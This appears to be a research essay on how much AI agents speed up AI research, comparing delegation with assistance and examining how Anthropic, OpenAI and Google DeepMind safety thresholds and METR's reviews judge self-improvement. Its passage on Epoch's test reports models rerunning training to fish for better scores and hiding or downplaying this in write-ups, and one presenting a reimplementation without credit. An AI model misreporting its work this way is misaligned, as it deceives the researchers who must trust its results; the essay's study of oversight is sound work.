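The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic of a job that needed very little attention. Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline (a chain of programs that pass data to one another), then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

Most jobs don't go so smoothly, and the ones that go wrong use up most of the attention. Suppose the request and review take 15 minutes, and a task the agent can't finish alone takes another hour of the researcher's time. (This is the earlier equation for one handed-over task, applied to a whole day.)

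| Tasks the agent finishes without help | Average attention per task | Tasks finished per day |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 61 minutes | 7.8 |
| 46% | 47 minutes | 10.1 |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 22.9 |
| 100% | 15 minutes | 32 |

Doubling the unassisted rate from 23% to 46% raises the researcher's output by only 29%. Nearly doubling it again, to 90%, raises output by 126%. So delegation could add fairly little for a long time and then a great deal within a few model releases.

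Researchers will usually hit another limit before they reach 32 tasks a day. Experiments may have to wait for chips, or the researcher may not have 640 ideas a month worth four hours each. Review can also become the limit again. If a careful review takes half an hour, the researcher can finish at most 16 tasks a day, even with an agent that never fails.

A large batch of AI results can need a lot of checking. On October 6, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. According to The Rundown AI, the company revised fourteen manuscripts the next day and withdrew three others after finding a sign error that undermined an argument and the work that depended on it.

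### How could we tell that the shift has happened?

To judge whether delegation is the main source of speedup, we could compare how long agents work with how long people work, count the tasks agents finish without intervention, or ask whether losing delegation would slow research more than losing assistance. The first two are easier to measure, but only the third is about where the speedup comes from.

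It needs a small calculation. Suppose researchers can delegate a share *s* of their work, measured by the time it would take without AI, and that this part goes *g*ᵈ times as fast. Assistance makes the rest *g*ᵃ times as fast. Researchers who lose delegation do everything with assistance, so their uplift is *g*ᵃ. Those who lose assistance still delegate, but do the rest by hand, and their uplift is 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*g*ᵈ). Delegation is the larger source of speedup when the second number is higher, which means that

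$$s > \frac{1 - 1/g_a}{1 - 1/g_d}.$$

If assistance makes work 1.5 times as fast and delegation makes it ten times as fast, the threshold is 37%:

| Share of work delegated | Uplift with both | Uplift without delegation | Uplift without assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.90 | 1.5 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 2.61 | 1.5 | 1.82 |
| 75% | 4.14 | 1.5 | 3.08 |

If assistance makes work twice as fast, the threshold rises to 56%. A company whose researchers benefit a lot from assistance therefore has to delegate more before delegation becomes the larger source of speedup. The calculation leaves out Cadillac tasks, which are probably more common in delegated work.

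Anthropic has published a number fairly close to *s*. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, weighted by human working time, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, which is a looser standard than delegation, and Claude produced some of the ratings. Suppose all of that 26% counted as delegated work, it went ten times as fast, and the overall uplift was 2. Assistance would then have made the other 74% about 1.6 times as fast. The uplift would have been 1.6 without delegation and only 1.3 without assistance, so assistance would still have been the larger source. But the share rose by 25 points in six months, so it may well have passed the threshold since.

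### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI has published more data on this than any other company, in its reports of September and November. Measured by working time, the shift there happened in the summer. Until June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours than people worked. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 eight-hour "agent-workdays" for every human workday. By October, according to The Rundown AI, the average had reached 5.7 per researcher, and over two thirds of researchers typically had four or more agents working at once at the busiest point of the day.

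By the share of tasks finished without help, the shift hadn't happened yet for tasks longer than two hours. The September report found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. The Rundown AI gives the estimates from the November report for the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in:

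| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains for seven months, but researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better models may not account for all of the increase. At Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute as of October.

Together, OpenAI's two reports allow a rough estimate of how much the interventions help. If fewer than half of the successful longer tasks were completed without an intervention, the success rate with help was more than twice the rate without it. The rate without help was 13% in March, so agents and people together would have succeeded at more than 26% of these tasks. The two reports may count tasks differently, but the estimate suggests that a test of the agents alone would have missed most of the successes.

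Success rates also vary widely around the averages, depending on the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model. With the invented times from the first table, those rates would let a researcher finish about 17 checks a day but only eight inference tasks. A researcher who mostly watches training runs could already delegate almost all of their work, while one who writes inference code could not.

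Agents also do little of the planning. OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. That category, technical help and monitoring of runs have all grown since, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the output in August.

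This doesn't prove that agents have little influence on plans. The decision to abandon a project fits in a sentence, while the code for one experiment can run to thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did all of it. Anthropic counted decisions instead and, according to The Decoder, said that people make only a single-digit percentage of the directional ones. That count can overstate agents' influence, because one choice of research programme can matter more than a thousand choices about what to try next.

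In OpenAI's interviews, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said people came up with the ideas they were asked about for GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that they would keep their edge in coming up with ideas.

When an agent answers a researcher's question, it also saves time for the colleague who would have answered it. OpenAI found that fewer researchers were coming to the office hours where other teams help with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main support channels also fell, and they don't appear to have moved to another channel.

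OpenAI hasn't published anything that directly shows whether losing assistance or delegation would slow its research more. The closest evidence is a survey of 101 people in the November report. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies that six people with agents produce as much as ten without, an uplift of 10/6 ≈ 1.7. The true figure would be lower if the last few people on a team add less than the first few. The choice was hypothetical, so the answers may not mean much. The question also covered agents in general, so 1.7 would be the combined effect of assistance and delegation. OpenAI could learn more by asking the same people how much headcount they would give up to keep agents that never ran unattended for more than five minutes.

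### What runtime doesn't show

Agent-workdays are the easiest of these numbers to misread. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 agent-workdays are 24.8 hours of running time per human workday, added up over every agent a researcher starts and every subagent those agents start. That is about the running time of one agent working day and night. The figure doesn't mean that research output is 3.1 times as high, or even that the agents did as much work as 3.1 people.

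Runtime also doesn't measure how much attention each task needs. If an agent runs for *D* hours on a task that takes *A* hours of attention, a researcher who does nothing else gets *D*/*A* hours of agent time per hour of work. A ratio of 3.1 could come from one-hour runs that each need 19 minutes of attention, or from three-hour runs that each need almost an hour. A researcher in the first case finishes about three times as many tasks as one in the second. The ratio would double, without helping anyone, if the agent worked at half the speed or spent half its time on a dead end.

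On some kinds of work, an agent runs for hours but saves very little labour. It could spend eight hours monitoring a training run overnight, where a person would have checked the graphs twice before bed and once in the morning. Catching a crash at two in the morning can still be worth a lot, since the chips would otherwise sit idle until someone woke up.

Spending has similar problems as a measure of speedup. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. The top tenth used more than $7,000 a day in August, and Udinmwen reports up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. OpenAI had earlier found that median agent use in its research department, measured in output tokens, grew 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, though nobody claims that research there sped up by that much.

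In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a comment on the November report, Grendel1209 (2026) notes that token use had risen by about 900% since July and that code per contributor had also climbed steeply. Experiments per researcher, which should be a closer measure of actual research, had nearly levelled out. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has almost doubled, reasoning that OpenAI has agents nearly as good and should show a similar acceleration.

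A shortage of chips could also explain the plateau. OpenAI describes compute as a limiting factor that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Some evidence comes from August, when new security rules limited where researchers could run the Astra model. In the workloads OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% within a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other uses ready for the chips. If that is normal, agents that prepare twice as many experiments mostly make the queue longer. They can still speed up research by making each experiment better, but a count of experiments wouldn't show it.

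So the plateau is decent evidence that code and tokens overstate progress at OpenAI, but weak evidence about Anthropic, which may have more chips per researcher or use them differently.

### Can agents supply the ideas?

If agents could also find the improvements worth making, delegation would save researchers much more than the labour of carrying them out. The public history of the NanoGPT speedrun makes it possible to compare what people and agents have contributed. Contestants try to train a small language model to a set level of performance as fast as possible on eight chips. METR (2026) classified all 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

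The classification had four levels of depth. A "shallow" record might change one setting or install a newer library, a "moderate" one needed some expertise, and a "deep" one contained a novel idea. METR's one example of a "breakthrough" is Muon, a new method for updating a model's internal numbers that developers of much larger models later adopted.

Four records credit an AI agent. All four were shallow or moderate and reused existing ideas, with or without changes. One agent, Station, noticed that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

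These four records are only weak evidence that agents have shallower ideas than people, because METR found them similar to recent human records picked at random. Each record also credits a person, and nobody has published how much that person directed the agent, how many attempts failed or how much computing the agent used. METR (2026) later added that reports of agents' contributions are biased towards successes and hard to compare with human effort.

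The human records may matter more for delegation. Shallow and moderate changes produced a speedup of about 21-fold, and deeper changes multiplied that by only about 1.5, for a total of 31-fold. Ideas imported unchanged from papers or libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6. If research inside companies is similar, agents could produce most of the progress without having any deep ideas.

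But someone had to invent the imported ideas, and a field can run out of ideas to import. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. The contest also uses a tiny model, and some tricks that work on it won't work on large models.

Much of the work in such a contest doesn't appear in the records. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had a model estimate the effort behind each record. The Decoder reports that both methods gave roughly 16 hours of human work for each 1% speedup, though METR considers the number very uncertain. Over the whole contest, which had reached a 33-fold speedup by then, that would be about 5,600 hours. Most of the time the contributors described went into ideas that didn't work. Testing ideas that may fail is well suited to delegation, since a program measures the result and nobody has to attend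 to the failures.

A test this summer suggests that agents can now do a lot of this. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. The agents had no internet access or human help. They started from a script that needed 3,290 steps, compared with 2,600 for the best human entry. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, got down to 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap. It had closed 41% after the first day and took 8.7 days overall. Claude Opus 5 came second with 54%.

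None of the runs found a fundamentally new method. Almost all the models found the same winning ideas, and the best models differed from the rest mainly in how carefully they ran experiments. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one bad result, or treated their own bugs as evidence against it. Stronger models repeated borderline tests, removed changes that had stopped helping, and retried failed ideas after the rest of the script had changed. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one, so a company that started a single run should expect less than 82%.

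The agents did far worse in Epoch AI's October test, which required something newer. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had to develop a new post-training technique, meaning one for the later stages of training. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Their results were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method developed by humans in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper describing that method.

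GPT-5.6 Sol got 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its technique made training much slower. Comparing scores after similar training times and excluding gains from repeated runs reduced this to 15%. In the full report, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5 at 2%, which is too little to count as an improvement.

Both models then oversold their work. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A researcher who delegated this project would have had to check every result, and in the attention model, that extra review time reduces how many projects they can hand over.

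Newer models that had apparently memorised the paper still didn't match the human result, and neither did Fable 5 when it was given the text, so the difficulty wasn't only in coming up with the idea. GPT-6 Astra came closest with a partial reimplementation, which it presented without naming the original.

Compute probably doesn't explain the gap between 82% and 2% for the same model, since 8.7 days on eight chips is about 1,700 hours of chip time, less than Epoch allowed. A more likely reason is that the speedrun rewards dozens of small gains from known techniques that a program can confirm, while Epoch's task needed one technique that clearly beat a strong baseline. By contrast, The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did routine post-training on a smaller model, Luna, by itself from a fairly underspecified prompt. Epoch tested only one human method, though, and a different one might have been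 easier or harder to match.

For now, agents seem able to take over much of the search for incremental improvements, while people still have to supply most of the new methods. How much this limits delegation depends on how much of a company's progress is incremental. Most of the progress in the NanoGPT contest was incremental.

### How soon?

Published forecasts differ by more than a decade, partly because they are about different events:

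| Who | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably in 2027 |
| OpenAI's target | An automated AI researcher works under human supervision | By March 2028 |
| Thomas Kwa, February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 (median) |

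OpenAI's date is a goal, and the company has an interest in sounding confident about it. But by its own measurements, it reached its previous goal, the research intern, on time. The success rates on its delegated tasks also support an early date. If the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents finish alone kept rising by three points a month, it would pass 85% by March 2028. This extrapolation is very crude, and a research project lasting months is much harder than a day's task.

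The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research.

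That evidence would be stronger if we knew how the speedup came about. If most of it comes from assistance, it depends on people's attention and could level off as they run out of hours, whereas with delegation each improvement in reliability adds more than the last. Such evidence may also understate the current pace because, as METR notes, progress in capabilities shows up only after a company has trained a better model. An estimate from this autumn therefore partly reflects how people worked last spring.

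Naam thinks the short forecasts rest on the wrong data. At 80% success, the original *AI 2027* scenario implies time horizons 111 times as long as the one OpenAI found on its own work, and 114 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario or METR's trend would predict. Harder delegated tasks may explain some of the slow growth, but not a hundredfold gap. That gap is a good reason to doubt forecasts that assume benchmark horizons apply to real research.

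In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. A long wait is easier to believe if chips are the main limit, because then even perfect agents would speed up research only modestly. The levelling off of experiments at OpenAI and the poor results in Epoch's test both suggest that chips are the main limit. Kwa's date comes from a simple eight-parameter model that METR published before most of this year's evidence existed.

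Delegation can become the main source of speedup well before full automation. In the earlier calculation, this happened when between 37% and 56% of the work was delegated. Claude was already leading 26% of Anthropic's work in August, so the shift could easily happen there in 2027 even if Erdil is right about full automation.

### Why scores of agents working alone will tell us more

When people step in on most tasks, an agent's autonomous score is a poor guide to how much it helps, because that depends heavily on how well the agent uses advice and how easy its mistakes are to fix. Both matter less as people step in less often. In the first table, where each failure takes up an hour, one more percentage point of unassisted success adds about 1.3% to a researcher's output when the agent succeeds 46% of the time, and about 2.9% when it succeeds 90% of the time.

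As researchers hand over whole tasks, their work also becomes more like the tests. Test designers have always measured what an agent does with complete instructions and no human time, which until recently was an unusual way to use one. A researcher who starts 30 agents in the morning and reads the results in the afternoon is using them in much the same way.

If chips replace attention as the limit, the useful measure changes again. Suppose one agent succeeds at 60% of tasks and uses $100 of computing per attempt, while another succeeds at 80% and uses $200. A team short of attention should choose the second, but a team with $10,000 to spend and time to check everything would get 60 successes from the first and only 40 from the second. Evaluators will therefore have to report the resources each attempt uses, as Prime Intellect does by comparing models at equal time, numbers of experiments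 and output tokens.

Which test people use will matter even more. Working alone on both tests, Fable 5 would look nearly ready to take over research if judged by the speedrun, but nowhere near ready if judged by Epoch's task. A company that delegates whole projects needs scores from tests that require the agent to find the idea and report the result honestly. An expert still has to check the write-up in such tests, so they will remain much rarer than tests that a program can mark.

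## Which of the two measures do safety thresholds rest on?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that links extra safety measures to AI's role in AI research. A threshold can depend on what an agent can do alone, how much it helps researchers, or how fast models are improving. Each company uses more than one of these, and a company could cross one kind of threshold while still far from another.

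### What the three policies count

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, gives two ways to meet its threshold for AI research. The first is that Anthropic's models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that progress has dramatically accelerated. This is the condition Cotra described, in which the pace has doubled, plausibly due in large part to AI. The policy compares the new pace with what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest pace it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much.

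In Anthropic's example of the doubling, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to triple in a year, so effective compute grew ninefold. Doubling that pace means 81-fold growth in a year, so if compute still only triples, efficiency has to grow 27-fold. Anthropic warns that this isn't the same as doubling researchers' productivity. By Cotra's method, a researcher uplift of 2 would speed up efficiency gains by a factor of √2 ≈ 1.41, and effective compute would grow only about 14-fold.

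OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) described it in May as still the foundation of how it manages severe risks. It has two levels for AI self-improvement:

- A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.
- A model reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months.

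OpenAI won't deploy a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model rated Critical, it also requires safeguards during development.

The fivefold speedup is much harder to reach than Anthropic's doubling. If compute keeps growing at its old rate and used to supply half of all progress, efficiency gains would have to come nine times as fast, which by Cotra's method takes a researcher uplift of 81. Doubling takes an uplift of 9. (Both figures leave out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.)

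OpenAI may be much closer to its High threshold. The median answer in its November survey implied that six people with agents do as much work as ten without them. That makes the agents worth two thirds of an extra colleague per person, which isn't far below one engineer each. The survey had no question about mid-career engineers, so the comparison is rough.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework separates automation of AI research from acceleration. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. It reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. The forecaster FutureSearch notes that DeepMind lists both levels as "not reached" for Gemini 4 Argon, which fits its finding of no significant end-to-end acceleration. FutureSearch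 gives a roughly 30% chance that a company will report a crossing by late 2027.

| Company | What AI can do alone | Help to researchers | Measured acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace all research staff at up to five times the cost | – | Twice the earlier pace, plausibly due in large part to AI |
| OpenAI | Critical: a superhuman research scientist | High: worth an engineer for every researcher | Critical: a new generation in a fifth of the 2024 time |
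| Google DeepMind | Do the work of any team improving AI at similar cost | – | Progress substantially faster than in the past |

No autonomous score directly measures anything in the "alone" column. A test supplies one problem and a way to mark the answer, while a research staff has to choose problems, notice when a result is wrong and decide what to drop. A low score can still be good evidence that a model couldn't replace the staff, because a model that can't do the well-defined parts of the job can't do the whole job.

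### Crossing one threshold without the other

A low autonomous score is much weaker evidence about acceleration. Suppose an agent never finishes a research task alone, but can always do an hour's worth of work with six minutes of a researcher's advice. Its autonomous score is zero. But if it can do this for everything researchers do, their uplift is 10, about what Cotra thinks it takes to double the pace of progress. The company would then meet Anthropic's acceleration condition even though the agent can't replace anyone.

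Conversely, a model could meet Anthropic's replacement condition without speeding up research. Suppose it could do everything a company's research staff do, at four times the cost. If the company spends $400 million a year on them, replacing them would cost $1.6 billion a year. The company would probably keep its staff, even though the model had met the condition.

Even a cheap replacement for researchers might not double the pace of progress, because experiments still need chips. If labour has an exponent of one third, as some economists' cost estimates suggest, ten times as much labour would speed up efficiency gains by a factor of about 2.2 and overall progress by a factor of about 1.6.

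The two conditions also differ in timing. A model could be able to replace the staff as soon as its training ends, but nobody can see whether it has sped up research until the company has trained better models with its help.

Progress could also double for reasons that have little to do with AI. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the recent speedup, and that staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed. Anthropic's policy deals with this by requiring only that a large contribution from AI be *plausible*. That seems sensible, since proof would probably take a long time to get.

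### February to May: a survey and a missing step

METR's reviews of Anthropic over the past year show how hard it is to judge from a test result whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Its tests of what the model could do alone had saturated, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

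METR objected to the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The miscount matters less than the sample size. Even if all 16 people had said no, up to about 17% of the staff could have disagreed (at 95% confidence, treating the 16 as a random sample). The staff could also all agree and still be wrong about what a model can do.

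METR's more important criticism was that the argument left out the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. This is the same gap as in the example of the agent that always needs advice. Anthropic had less excuse for it because its policy already contained a condition about doubling the rate of progress. In April, Anthropic reworded that condition, which readers had found unclear, and said the change didn't significantly alter the policy's substance.

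METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on what had happened since Opus 4.6 came out. METR's own evaluations suggested that the model couldn't do research in key fields by itself, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them.

That is good evidence against full automation, but it is less useful for judging acceleration, because people outside a company might not hear that its researchers were working much faster. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models began improving at nearly twice the old pace in October 2025, several months before the February report, although METR thinks AI accounted for less of the increase at first.

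### August and September: less than two

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before, according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company still held that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and METR (2026) published a preliminary evaluation of it. METR set out to judge whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR had API access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, including a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun and a dataset of conceptual arguments, which tests a kind of reasoning that is hard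 to score with a program.

These tasks are most relevant to the claim about the future. If Opus 5.5 can find many ways to speed up training on its own, researchers can hand that work over to it. But the tasks don't measure how much faster researchers would do the rest of their work with its help, or how much a little advice would improve the result.

Opus 5.5's scores bear only indirectly on the claim about the past. Anthropic built the model with the help of earlier models, so its scores reflect what that research produced, not how people and AI divided the work. Scores far above the trend would have suggested that research had sped up, but one model is very little evidence about the pace of research.

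Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 puts the model's research abilities at or slightly above those of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic concluded that it was "far from substituting" for the company's researchers and engineers, and that internal measures showed no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. It added that external testing was consistent with this. The external support is weaker than that sounds, since METR said its work wasn't meant to verify claims about any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. (METR drafted the summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text.)

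### November: plausibly over the line

Six weeks later, METR published its review of the August risk report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic was using on July 15 had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. July 15 was more than two months before the release of Opus 5.5.

By then METR had much better evidence, including the private version of the risk report and the internal data from its assessment of acceleration at Anthropic. Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models and worked from records and interviews. METR's conclusion about the threshold therefore rested on company data about the pace of progress, not on new tests of agents.

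Anthropic's position also changed. In early November, it wrote in its S-1, the document a company files in the US before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who didn't take part in METR's assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already met it, based on METR's public report and the wording of the policy. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out the policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

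Part of the disagreement may be about what has to double. The system card refers to an acceleration attributable to AI, which seems to mean that AI alone must double the pace. The policy requires the *overall* pace to double, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part. Suppose the pace rises to 2.2 times its old value and AI causes 80% of the increase. AI alone would have raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.96, so the company would meet the policy's condition but not the system card's.

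The policy's condition is also harder to meet than METR's headline figure of 1.9 suggests. METR compared the recent pace with Anthropic's average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained pace as one of its baselines. Brinsa notes that a slow stretch before late 2025 could have made the later increase look larger. If Anthropic's fastest three generations had improved 20% faster than METR's baseline, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. The policy also concerns capabilities as a whole, while METR limited its estimate to well-specified tasks.

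Under the policy, a doubling counts whether Anthropic has observed it or only expects it. "May imminently meet" isn't quite an expectation, but it is close enough that Anthropic should explain the difference. On the public evidence, it is hard to be confident either way about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

### Which kind of trigger works best?

The main advantage of testing agents on their own is that anyone with access to a model can do it before release. METR needed ten business days for Opus 5.5 and could give the same tasks to another company's model. A sceptic could rerun the tests to check the result, but nobody outside Anthropic can check results based on its internal data. A threshold based on these tests could also take effect before a company starts using a model widely in its own research.

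But such tests saturate, as Anthropic's already had by February, and Kinniment and colleagues find that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. The tests also don't measure the acceleration that comes from people and AI working together. This matters less for the replacement and automation thresholds, which are about what models could do without the staff.

A company can also measure how much a model helps researchers before releasing it. It could give some of its researchers the new model and others the old one, as METR did in its fixed-task pilot. The comparison would include the benefit of an agent that needs advice. This would be harder for OpenAI because its baseline is how researchers worked in 2024, and few still work that way. OpenAI would have to chain together comparisons between successive models or ask people to estimate the difference.

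Measured acceleration is closest to the harm. Anthropic worries about AI research partly because faster progress could bring other dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons development, before anyone is ready for them. If the pace of progress doubles, that danger is the same whether researchers delegated everything to AI or steered every step. A measure of overall pace also captures abilities that test designers forgot to include, as long as those abilities lead to better models.

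The drawback is delay. METR published its judgement of the July 15 models on November 5, 113 days later. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old pace, it made more than seven months' worth of progress at the old pace in that time. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, though it must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than any it has already analysed.

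Acceleration thresholds also depend on data the company controls. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that companies with a commercial interest in continuing shouldn't certify their own thresholds. It points out that self-improvement was the only risk tracked in the GPT-5.5 system card that had no outside evaluator, and that OpenAI never defines what makes a research scientist "superhuman". The complaint about definitions applies less to the fivefold speedup, which is quantified, but outsiders would still need OpenAI's records to check it.

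Once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold, it requires outside review if the public risk report omits information readers need to judge the risk. Reviewers would get the report with only legally necessary redactions. If Anthropic also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would delay development and deployment as needed until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk.

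But Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold. The required review starts only after that judgement, which is the one that most needs checking, and a company can delay the review by calling 1.97 "less than two". METR's November review avoided this problem because Anthropic invited METR in before declaring that it had crossed the threshold. The policy suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding consequences. A modest uplift in a trial, or a high score on a test that agents can't yet saturate, could trigger a mandatory outside review of the company's data on acceleration.
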